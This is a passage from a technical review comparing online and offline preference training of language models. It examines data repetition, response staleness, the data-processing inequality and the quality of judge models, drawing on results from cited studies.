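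They also respond to the suggestion that online training was certain to do better. In most reinforcement learning, a learner that interacts with its environment receives true rewards that an offline learner never receives. Their online run had more responses and machine labels than the offline run, but both runs relied on the same original preferences.

Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to measuring C minus B. Their DPO runs for instruction following used the same reward model and differed mainly in the refresh interval $s$. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge and win rates adjusted for response length, the starting model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2%, and online DPO 83.1%. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO scored 38.3% and online DPO 60.1%, a smaller gap but still over 20 points.

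How to interpret that gap depends on whether the frozen model wrote new responses when a prompt came up again. If it did, the gap is C minus B. If the run reused the model's first responses, the gap is C minus A, and repetition could explain much of it, since each prompt came up about 47 times. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that training on responses from an updated model is important, which follows more directly if the frozen model wrote new responses.

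Repetition probably played a smaller part in their mathematics experiments, which drew on more than 250,000 problems. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 47.4% for the starting model to 53.7% with offline DPO and 58.7% with online DPO. A run that refreshed the model generating the responses only once every 100 updates reached 58.9%. If repetition was rare, the gap of about 5 points between offline and online DPO is mostly an effect of which model generated the responses, and that model could be quite out of date without losing the benefit.

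These experiments also show why it is hard to vary only one thing. In some runs, the reference model in the DPO loss was updated together with the model that writes the responses, which adds another difference from offline training. Keeping the reference fixed would make the comparison cleaner, but when Lanchantin and colleagues did so in online mathematics training, responses could become drastically shorter and performance fell. An experimenter who keeps the reference fixed in every arm may therefore be testing a version of online training that a careful developer would not use.

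Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, took particular care to be fair to the offline method. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used DPO for both methods with the same settings and number of updates, and spent a lot of time tuning the offline runs. They write that only the training data differed. For the online method, they generated 25 responses to each prompt with a model, then used a reward model trained on the original preferences to pick the best and worst. Online DPO still performed better than offline DPO.

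That "only" covers several changes at once, including who wrote the responses, who judged them, and the selection of extremes from 25 candidates. In a follow-up experiment that narrows these down, Swamy and colleagues built a new preference dataset in which the starting model wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset did about as well as training on the starting model's responses with labels from the reward model. The model trained with offline DPO improved further after it wrote new responses and was trained on them.

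More responses from the starting model gave little benefit, while responses from a later model gave some. This suggests that it matters which model writes the responses. It isn't a clean estimate of C minus B in the four-arm design, because the judge and the selection rule also changed, and the further training began from a model that was already better.

To test whether the amount of data matters, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set in the same paper, and the win rate barely changed. This result doesn't support the suspicion that online methods do better because they train on more data. But the extra pairs were responses to new prompts and were added to a run that was already online, so the result is weak evidence about an offline run that repeats a small dataset many times.

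### The case for continuing to study offline methods

Even a large total effect in favour of online training wouldn't show that every developer should use it. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that offline methods need no further feedback from users and so suit situations where feedback is late or unavailable. A developer in that situation can't run arm C with the judge whose preferences matter, however well that arm performs elsewhere.

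Sometimes generating the responses is the main expense. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, and chose offline DPO to avoid the high cost of online interaction. The fine-tuned starting model made several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. After filtering, this produced about 21,000 preference pairs. Each new response from such an agent is another complete attempt at a task, so free scoring would remove only part of the cost of online training.

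*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to keep working on offline methods. Most of the evidence for online training comes from experiments with DPO and similar losses, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap. Many researchers who favour online training still use DPO within it, so improving the loss can benefit both approaches. Offline training is also simpler, which helps with early prototypes and small budgets.

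The first two reasons support different conclusions. If a better loss improves offline and online training equally, the gap is unchanged. To narrow it, the new loss would have to fix a weakness that hurts offline training more. Hu and colleagues suggest one candidate, DPO's inability to learn from prompts without preference labels, to which some researchers attribute its disadvantage. One version of their method, EXPO, adds a term that trains on unlabelled responses from the starting model. An offline run could then use as many new responses as an online run without extra labels from the judge.

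A second version of EXPO, without that term, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7% for DPO. That comparison did not include an online run, so it is unclear how much a better offline loss could narrow the online lead.

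## Repeating old pairs and generating new ones

The difference between arms A and B depends on how much repeating an old pair helps the model compared with training on a new one. If both helped equally, the online run's larger supply of pairs would give it no advantage. If repeats harmed the model, an online run could do better simply because the offline run had trained for too long. The effect of a repeat probably also changes during training, since a second pass over a pair may improve the model even if a twentieth does not.

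### What a repeated pair adds

Repeating a pair adds no new information about the judge's preferences. It can still be useful because DPO updates are small, and training on a pair once may barely change how the model ranks the two responses.

Repeating a pair with the same noisy label can train the model as if that label were certain. Suppose a judge would prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model their scores differ by 1, so the pair's margin, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, should also settle at 1. If the judge labelled the pair again each time it was presented, 73% of the updates would raise the margin and 27% would lower it. At a margin of 1, the upward updates have a weight of 0.27 and the downward ones a weight of 0.73, so they cancel on average.

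A stored pair has only one label, so each repeat trains the model to prefer the same response. The updates shrink as the margin grows, but they never reverse, and the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. If the judge chose the worse response, training reinforces that mistake each time the pair is repeated. Online training rarely labels the same pair twice, but it collects labels on many similar pairs, so random errors partly cancel, while systematic errors remain.

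A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training pairs while the responses it writes stop improving or get worse. This is hard to detect from the training loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through five epochs of DPO on human comparisons and checked whether the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The loss fell steadily, but the model's ranking changed for few pairs before it began to overfit. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

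The loss measures movement from the reference model, so it can fall without changing which response is more probable. Suppose the log probability of the rejected response starts 10 higher than that of the preferred one, and training halves the gap to 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, but the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Repeating the pair might eventually reverse the order, but by then the model may have overfitted many other pairs.

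Repeating the same pairs for a few epochs has often had only a small measured effect. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used DPO to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid a subject when told not to mention it. The success rate rose from 65.6% to 80.2% in the first epoch, then to 81.2% and 82.8% in the next two. The paper suggests that a high $\beta$ of 0.5 may explain the small later gains. The remaining cases may also have been hard, in which case new pairs would have added little too. Telling these explanations apart would require a run on new pairs.

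*RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several modifications of DPO, reports its best results after three epochs and slightly worse ones after four. The AlpacaEval scores after two and four epochs were almost the same, at 50.9 and 50.6. The other settings had been chosen for three-epoch runs, which gave three epochs an advantage.

### The 2024 online AI feedback study

A much longer run produced a clearer decline. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, to summarise Reddit posts. Their offline run used human comparisons collected in advance, and their online run used pairs generated by the current model and labelled by the larger PaLM 2-L. During training, another model, Gemini Pro, compared each run's summaries with the starting model's.

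Both methods soon beat the starting model by a wide margin. Near step 3,500, however, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply, while online DPO's kept rising and passed it after step 4,000. The pattern was the same when PaLM 2-L did the evaluation. Guo and colleagues concluded that the offline model had rapidly overfitted its fixed preferences.

They do not state the size of the preference dataset, so the number of epochs can only be estimated. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), whose training procedure they followed for their reinforcement learning baselines, gives 92,000 comparisons for the summarisation data, while *From r to Q* (2024) gives 64,832. The table shows the number of offline epochs at four points in training, calculated from the number of updates and the batch size of 128, assuming that the run used all of one of these sets.

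| Point in training | Updates | Pair presentations | Epochs with 92,000 pairs | Epochs with 64,832 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible change in behaviour | about 2,000 | about 256,000 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Sharp offline drop | about 3,500 | 448,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Online DPO passes offline DPO | about 4,000 | 512,000 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Late in the run | 12,000 | 1,536,000 | 16.7 | 23.7 |

By either count, an offline run would already be repeating its pairs after 2,000 updates. The sharp drop came in the fifth or seventh epoch, somewhat later than the slight decline in *RainbowPO*. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* trained its reward models on fixed comparisons only until their loss and accuracy levelled off, which took two or three epochs.

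What this experiment seems to show depends on when training stops. At step 3,000, online DPO was not yet ahead of the offline model. At step 12,000, it was far ahead, but by then the offline model had been through its data perhaps 17 or 24 times. A reader who saw only the final models could easily mistake the harm from overtraining the offline model for a benefit of online training.

Repetition is a plausible cause of the drop, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. By step 3,500 the online run had trained on 448,000 distinct pairs, about five to seven times as many as the offline run. Its pairs also came from a different model and judge. A run like arm B, with labels from PaLM 2-L, would have shown whether the drop disappeared without repetition.

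The late drop can't explain the human evaluation results, because Guo and colleagues chose the best-performing online and offline models before it began. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best. The table gives the online model's results against the offline model, including for IPO and SLiC, two other losses that learn directly from preference pairs.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Online losses | Online quality | Offline quality |
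|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summarisation, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summarisation, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The evaluation was probably less precise than the two decimal places suggest. The summarisation percentages for DPO match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses in 91 comparisons, or a multiple of those numbers. Even with 91 comparisons, 58 wins against 7 losses would be very unlikely if the models were equally good.

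Online DPO also wrote longer responses, which raters often prefer. To check whether length explained the result, Guo and colleagues sorted the summaries into six groups by length and found that online DPO scored higher than the other methods at a given length. The advantage at each method's best checkpoint therefore seems real, but it comes from the whole online procedure, including its judge. In a four-way comparison, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6%, and a version of RLHF with machine labels 3%. Both RLHF methods also generated new summaries throughout training, so new responses were not enough by themselves.

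### Decline within one epoch

A model can also get worse before it has seen any pair twice. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to respond to people seeking counselling. Their preference dataset had 34,329 training pairs, with responses from 20 language models and scores from GPT-4o. In a controlled experiment, they trained for one epoch either on these pairs or on pairs of responses that the starting model wrote and a reward model ranked.

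With the stored pairs, the win rate against GPT-4o rose and then fell within the epoch for both model sizes. The win rate was steadier with pairs generated by the starting model. Those pairs also gave consistently better results for the smaller model, while the larger model's results were roughly equal to those of its best checkpoint trained on the stored pairs.

Zhang and colleagues call the second kind of training "online", but note that it amounts to one round of an iterative method. The model that generated the pairs did not change during the epoch, so both runs were offline by the usual definition, and updating that model cannot explain the steadier curve. The curve may have been steadier because the training responses were close to what the model already wrote, though the two runs also had different judges.

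Some stored pairs could share a response, because each client message had four responses and each response could appear in several pairs. But performance could fall before any pair was repeated. Limiting both methods to one epoch therefore gives them the same number of distinct pairs, but still leaves the problem of when to stop training.

The gap was larger in their main experiment, where the generating model did change. Offline DPO won 58.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o for the smaller model and 72.9% for the larger one. An iterative version, which regularly wrote and ranked new responses, won 69.4% and 87.0%. Training lasted 1,600 updates with 64 pairs in each, which would take an offline run through its stored pairs about three times. The iterative version's lead could therefore come from both avoiding repeats and using a more recent model.

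### Evidence from repeated text

Research on pretraining has measured the value of repetition much more precisely. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with different amounts of repeated text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times had a final validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once.

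They summarised their results in a formula for the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats, one less than the number of epochs. The constant $R^*$, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The table shows what this implies.

| Epochs on the same text | Equivalent epochs of new text | Value of the last epoch relative to new text |
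|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 44 | 15.1 | 6% |

If preference pairs behaved in the same way, three epochs on 10,000 pairs would help about as much as one epoch on 28,700 new pairs. Arms A and B would then perform almost equally, because the online run's extra pairs would add little. Training for 47 epochs, as in the instruction-following experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, would help only about as much as one epoch on 15 times as many new pairs.

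There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to preference pairs. A passage of text gives the model a prediction to learn at every token, while a preference pair has one label for two whole responses. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their models on unseen text from the same source as the training text, whereas a DPO model has to write its own responses, which can become less like the stored ones as training continues. Finally, the formula allows repeats to become worthless but never harmful, yet the loss of the models trained for 44 epochs began to rise partway through training.

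Dataset size also matters. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analysed linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning, and showed mathematically that larger datasets can be repeated more times before further passes stop helping. A fixed constant such as 15 is therefore unlikely to suit every dataset. If the result carries over, a preference dataset with tens of thousands of pairs should lose its value after fewer epochs than a text collection with billions of tokens.

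*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) made a comparison very similar to that between arms A and B. It compared a model that reuses a limited set of examples (the "Real World") with one that trains on new examples from the same source at every step (the "Ideal World"). Their test results were usually close, but the gap grew when the dataset was small or when training did not use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples. Preference datasets are often small and rarely augmented, so they may be among the exceptions. Because both worlds draw examples from the same source, the results can inform an estimate of B minus A but not of C minus B.

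Later work has found cases where much more repetition helps. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) argues that the common advice to stop at about four epochs mainly reflects experience with huge collections of web text. It cites the language model Phi-4, which gained from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate long worked solutions and held the number of updates constant, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. More epochs on fewer examples consistently gave better scores on mathematics and science questions, though the gains faded at around 32 to 64 epochs. Scores improved as the model memorised the training set, so memorisation does not always make a model's own answers worse.

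Supervised fine-tuning comes after pretraining and so is closer to DPO, but the losses differ. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of one good response, and a probability can't exceed 1. DPO also lowers the probability of a rejected response, and the logarithm of that probability can fall without limit. Dozens of epochs are safe when a model imitates solutions, but the same number could push a DPO model much further than its developers intended.

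### Repeating prompts with new responses

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores answers against their group's average, as the method of Wang and colleagues does. They varied how often each problem appeared while keeping the total number of appearances constant. Using each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss of performance, but 100 times led to clear overfitting.

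Every run generated new answers each time it used a prompt, so all the runs had roughly the same number of distinct answers. The result supports online training with a small set of prompts, but it doesn't similarly support training a model offline on the same pair 25 times.

The overfitting at 100 repeats also shows that a model can adapt too closely to the prompts themselves, even when the responses are new. The number of repeats that leads to overfitting must vary between experiments, because benchmark scores in Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs kept improving after far more than 100 visits to the same problem. Tan and colleagues tested only mathematics with answers that a program could check, so preference training could begin to overfit its prompts after a quite different number of repeats.

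### Several updates on the model's own responses

A developer can reuse a response for a few updates and then discard it, instead of using it only once or keeping it for the whole run. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates two effects of this reuse: training repeats the response, and the response becomes stale because the model has changed since generating it. Responses in a large batch can become stale even if training uses each one only once.

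One experiment on staleness varied the number of responses the model wrote at a time from 64 to 256 and used each response once, in updates of 64. With 256 responses, the last update in each round used responses that were three updates old. The first tests used PPO on artificial tasks. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, smaller and fresher batches gave better results. When it favoured responses of average length, freshness made little difference. On a more realistic instruction-following task, two methods other than PPO also did worse with staler responses.

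*AIPO* (2024) found a similar pattern in iterative preference training. With the total amount of data held constant, generating fewer pairs per round and refreshing the model more often improved peak performance and made training more stable. Each refresh also updated the reference model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the responses' age. More rounds of training made the responses much longer, which eventually limited the gains.

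Tajwar and colleagues tested repetition by making several passes over each batch of responses before generating another. On the short-response task, PPO performed about as well with eight passes as with one. For the same number of updates, eight passes need an eighth as many generated responses. They also tested a method that samples several responses and trains the model to imitate the best one. Two passes worked better than one for this method, but many more hurt its performance.

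Their explanation is that PPO stops learning from a response once its probability has changed too much since the model generated it. The imitation method lacks this safeguard, so repeated updates pull the model back towards its older behaviour and reduce exploration. Standard DPO doesn't account for a response's age either, so an old pair with a narrow margin keeps its full influence on training. The result for eight passes therefore applies only to PPO and doesn't show how many repeats are safe for DPO.

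More recent studies of reasoning models keep old answers for longer but take extra precautions. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) fills part of each batch with recent stored answers so that fewer new ones have to be generated. Reusing them without adjustment would bias the updates, because the current model would write them with different frequency. The method corrects for this by comparing each answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that wrote it.

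*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deletes stored answers older than a set limit and favours answers whose scores were far from their group's average, since these have the largest effect on training. The method outperformed both ordinary GRPO and simpler forms of reuse for three sizes of model on five mathematics benchmarks. But it adds old answers to a full batch of new ones, so some of the improvement could come from using more answers per update than ordinary GRPO does.

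As a preference pair ages, its label stays as accurate as it was when the judge gave it, but the current model becomes less likely to write either response. Correcting a mistake the model no longer makes is of little use, so an age limit may suit DPO as well. However, Yoo and colleagues tested only single answers with GRPO, and the best limit for pairs could be shorter or longer than theirs.

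## New responses ranked by a judge trained on old preferences

Online training needs rankings of its new responses, but these don't always require new human labels. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, for example, a reward model learns from the same labelled pairs that offline DPO uses directly, then ranks the new responses. Both methods start from the same human labels, but the online run trains on many more pairs. Whether the extra pairs count as more data depends on what information the judge's rankings contain.

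### The data-processing argument

Suppose a teacher learns an examiner's taste from 100 essays the examiner marked, then marks 1,000 more. The extra marks may help a student, but they contain no further evidence from the examiner, because the teacher is only applying what they learned from the first 100.

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let $T$ be the labellers' preferences, $D$ the stored pairs with their labels, $J$ the judge trained on them, and $G$ all the new pairs that the judge ranks. The starting model is $M$. The mutual information $I(T; G \mid M)$ is the amount, in bits, that someone who already has $M$ could learn about $T$ from $G$. The inequality is

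$$I(T; G \mid M) \le I(T; J \mid M) \le I(T; D \mid M).$$

Training a judge on labels and using it to rank new responses can lose information about the labellers but cannot add any. Each label is a choice between two responses, so it carries at most one bit. If the stored responses carry no information about the labellers, 10,000 labels provide at most 10,000 bits, however many new pairs the judge ranks.

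Swamy and colleagues use this argument against the idea that a model's own responses are valuable in themselves. To conclude from it that online training cannot do better, one has to accept three premises:

- The judge learned about these preferences only from the old labels and from the starting model, which the offline learner also has.
- Generating responses adds only randomness that has nothing to do with the labellers.
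- A lack of information is what limits the learner.

The inequality follows from the premises about the judge and about generation alone. Applying it to results also requires the premise about the learner, which is the easiest to doubt. A proof adds no information to its axioms, yet most students learn something from reading it. Similarly, a model can learn from a new ranking how the old preferences apply to a mistake it is making now, even if a perfect learner could have worked this out from the old labels.

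Sampling ordinary text adds no information beyond the preference data, because it involves no contact with the labellers or the outside world. Swamy and colleagues point out that one could in theory calculate the best model for a given reward model without sampling, so sampling is just a practical way to do the calculation. New information does enter if the model runs code or searches the web while responding, or if a program checks the response against a known solution, because those results contain facts that were not in the preference data.

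### Online gains from the same labels

Under ideal conditions, the two methods should produce the same model, since both fit scores to the same labels. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solutions if the reward model and the language model can represent the same sets of scores and training always finds the true optimum. If the loss includes a reference model, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best possible language model.

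Their summarisation experiments come close to these conditions. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, and trained each reward model from the same starting model and on the same human labels as the offline run. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the finished model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
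|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not tested |
| DPO on the starting model's responses, ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on that model's responses, ranked by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Ranking new responses from the starting model raised the win rate by about 6 points over offline DPO for both model sizes, although the theory had predicted a tie. The evaluation used 600 posts, which gives each win rate a sampling error of about 2 points, so the gain is probably real.

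Swamy and colleagues call this method online DPO, but the run was offline by the usual definition, because the starting model wrote all the responses before training on them began. The run took as many updates as one epoch of offline DPO and repeated no pairs, so the gain can't come from extra pairs or from updating the generating model. It must come from using the starting model's own responses instead of the human dataset's responses, which other models wrote, or from using a reward model to choose the best and worst of 25 candidates.

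Updating the model that generates responses had a less consistent effect. For the smaller model, a second stage of training on the offline model's own responses reached 59.3%, compared with 52.2% for a second offline epoch. For the larger model, the two-stage run scored 1.4 points lower than a single stage on the starting model's responses, a difference within the sampling error.

### Generating and verifying

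Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reader can notice that a summary leaves out the main point without being able to write a good summary. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are best according to some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search among all language models for one that fits the labels.

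The explanation for why the reward model would find the simple rule relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Network size can't explain it, because the reward model has about as many parameters as the language model. The two-stage method doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because it makes better use of information that was already in the labels.

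Some measurements support this account. At 1.4 billion parameters, a separate reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 on preference pairs it hadn't seen, compared with 0.526 for the scores implied by a DPO model. Removing the reference model from the DPO loss raised the DPO figure to 0.567, so the reference explains part of the difference. The order was the same at 2.8 billion parameters. In a separate test, reward models chose the best of up to 25 summaries from a larger language model. Small reward models did nearly as well as one the size of the language model, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large network.

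Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks in which judging a response should be no easier than writing one. If their explanation is right, ranking new responses should have no advantage on those tasks.

One task was to summarise a post in two words. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and a further stage on new responses raised this only to 23.2%. In the other task, the preferred summary was the one with the higher ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A judge would need to know the hidden text to score responses perfectly, and a model that knew the text could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and 0.352 after a further stage with the reward model. A second offline epoch reached 0.358, so there was still some room for improvement.

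Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. The two-word responces came from sampling at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable words nearly every time. Many of the 25 candidates were therefore probably identical or nearly so, which would have given the reward model few distinct responses to choose from. With the hidden references, the reward model may have been a poor judge. An experiment that varied the difficulty of judging while keeping the judge's accuracy and the variety of candidates constant would be stronger evidence.

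### PPO and DPO from shared preferences

In a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller advantage. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets. DPO used each dataset directly. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to score new responses to the same prompts. They limited the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for both methods and tested the models on 11 benchmarks.

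| Category | PPO minus DPO, average in points |
|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher overall score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The choice of dataset mattered more. DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

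This comparison is less controlled than that of Swamy and colleagues because PPO and DPO use different loss functions and would differ even if they used the same responses. Ivison and colleagues also found that the PPO models were much more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the gains in reasoning. PPO's average lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points, so an online method's advantage can look much larger on one test than across a broad set.

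### Distilling the judge into offline training

If the online method benefits from its judge, an offline run might get some of the same benefit by using the judge on the stored pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* tests this with a method called DP3O. It first trains a reward model on the human labels. The reward model then estimates the probability $p_J$ that the preferred response in each stored pair really is better, and DPO uses a mixture of the label and this estimate as its target:

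$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p_J, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[q \log p_\theta + (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)\big].$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the language model's log ratios imply. With $\alpha = 1$, the judge has no influence and the loss is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0$, the model learns only from the judge's estimate. If that estimate is 73%, the margin settles at about 1 instead of growing without limit as the pair is repeated.

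In the controlled experiments, a reward model based on Mistral-7B simulated the labeller and also evaluated the results. The trained models had 2.8 billion parameters. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 1.55 hours |
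| Iterative DPO, with the language model's own log ratios as judge | 66.76% | not given |
| Iterative DPO, with a separate reward model as judge | 72.69% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | 74.25% | not given |

The paper describes DP3O as "comparable" to iterative DPO, but on this average DP3O closes only about half the gap. Their win rates are close against the starting model, at 82.65% for DP3O and 84.30% for iterative DPO, but further apart against the dataset's preferred responses, at 53.24% and 61.09%.

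The amount of preference data can't explain the gap. Each of the three iterations used a different third of the prompts for one epoch, so both methods trained once on one pair per prompt. The iterative run, however, chose each pair from eight candidates.

These results also roughly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the new responses. Adding the judge to offline training raised the win rate by 4.7 points, and generating new responses without a separate judge raised it by 3.5. Doing both, with the judge's probabilities as targets, raised it by 11.0, more than the sum of the separate gains. New responses therefore seem to help on their own, but they help more when a better judge ranks them.

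The paper's theoretical explanation resembles that of Swamy and colleagues. If a learner chooses the best-fitting function from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ that includes the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average error after $n$ labels is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The error is the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true preference probabilities. A smaller set gives a lower upper limit on this error, and a separate reward model may effectively have the smaller set because its last layer reduces a response to one number. But comparing the two upper limits doesn't show which error is larger. The theorem also concerns responses like those in the training data, while an online judge ranks responses from a model that keeps changing.

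An experiment with random labels gives more direct support. After three epochs, a DPO model had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while a reward model built from the same starting model with the same training settings did no better than guessing. A judge that resists memorising can filter out some of the errors in human labels before the language model learns from them.

### Judges that know more than the labels

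In many online systems, the judge has information that the offline learner lacks. It may have more parameters, or its developers may have trained it on other text and preferences. The inequality still limits what the judge could have learned from the old labels, but not what it learned from other sources.

Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this can matter. Their prompted judge relied on its general training, not on the human comparisons used in the offline run. They repeated their online summarisation run with PaLM 2 judges of three sizes. They always trained the smallest model, PaLM 2-XS, and used Gemini Pro to evaluate the results.

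| Judge during training | Online wins against starting model | Online wins against offline DPO | Online wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.8% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 87.46% |

In all three runs, the current model wrote new responses throughout training. With the two smaller judges, the online model lost to offline DPO more often than it won. Only with the largest judge did it have an advantage, which was large. The experiment compares human labels on old responses with machine labels on new ones, and which method won depended on the quality of the machine labels. It therefore cannot show that new responses are better than old ones when the preferences come from the same source.

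Online training can beat offline DPO even with a weak judge. When Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S to be helpful, using the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the judge, the online model beat offline DPO in 59.44% of comparisons. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it won 89.26%. They attribute the small judge's success to the difference between choosing a response and writing one, which Swamy and colleagues later emphasised.

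Ranking new responses with a reward model trained on a judge's preferences can also work much worse than having the judge rank them directly. Guo and colleagues trained one online DPO model with PaLM 2-L ranking each new pair of responses, and another with the fixed reward model from their machine-feedback version of RLHF doing the ranking. The second model won less than 30% of comparisons with the first. They suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the language model's responses grew less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

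Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model made less difference when it learned from the same labels. Increasing it from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger model had probably learned more mathematics before preference training, which would explain why it helped on GSM8K. Adding other preference datasets raised the 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench, a direct test of judging, from 61.0 to 79.8. Yet the language model trained with it scored slightly lower on average, at 61.6, so a reward model that judges better on a test does not always produce a better language model.

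A judge's general knowledge is also a poor substitute for labels when labellers have particular tastes. In another DP3O experiment, a prompted 2-billion-parameter model agreed with the simulated labeller on 52.2% of pairs, hardly more than chance, while a reward model trained on that labeller's choices agreed on 82.4%.

### When the judge is wrong

The data-processing inequality limits how much information a judge can provide about the labellers, but it doesn't limit the harm a bad judge can do. The DP3O experiments measured that harm by randomly reversing some of the simulated labels.

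| Share of labels reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.26% | 67.95% | 72.69% |
| 30% | 49.13% | 59.60% | 54.40% |
| 45% | 37.62% | 39.89% | 11.33% |

With 45% of the labels reversed, the iterative model won only 16.76% of comparisons with its starting model, so training had made it much worse. Offline DPO still won 52.10%. Random errors in the stored labels partly cancel when a model trains on them directly. A reward model fitted to those labels probably turns some of the errors into consistent mistakes, which then affect its scores for every new response. Choosing the highest-scored and lowest-scored of eight candidates would make this worse by favouring responses whose scores are badly wrong. DP3O avoids the worst of the damage because it uses only the stored pairs, and an uncertain prediction from its judge is a probability close to one half.

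A judge can also be accurate in general and still be a poor target for online training. *CroCo*, in which online DPO did worse than offline DPO on Danish tasks, used an external reward model trained on English preferences. That reward model chose the better response in 88.2% of pairs on a test covering 23 languages. The offline run had an unusually large supply of responses, since the language model wrote 64 for each prompt before training and the reward model scored them all. The highest-scoring response was used as the preferred one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average was used as the rejected one.

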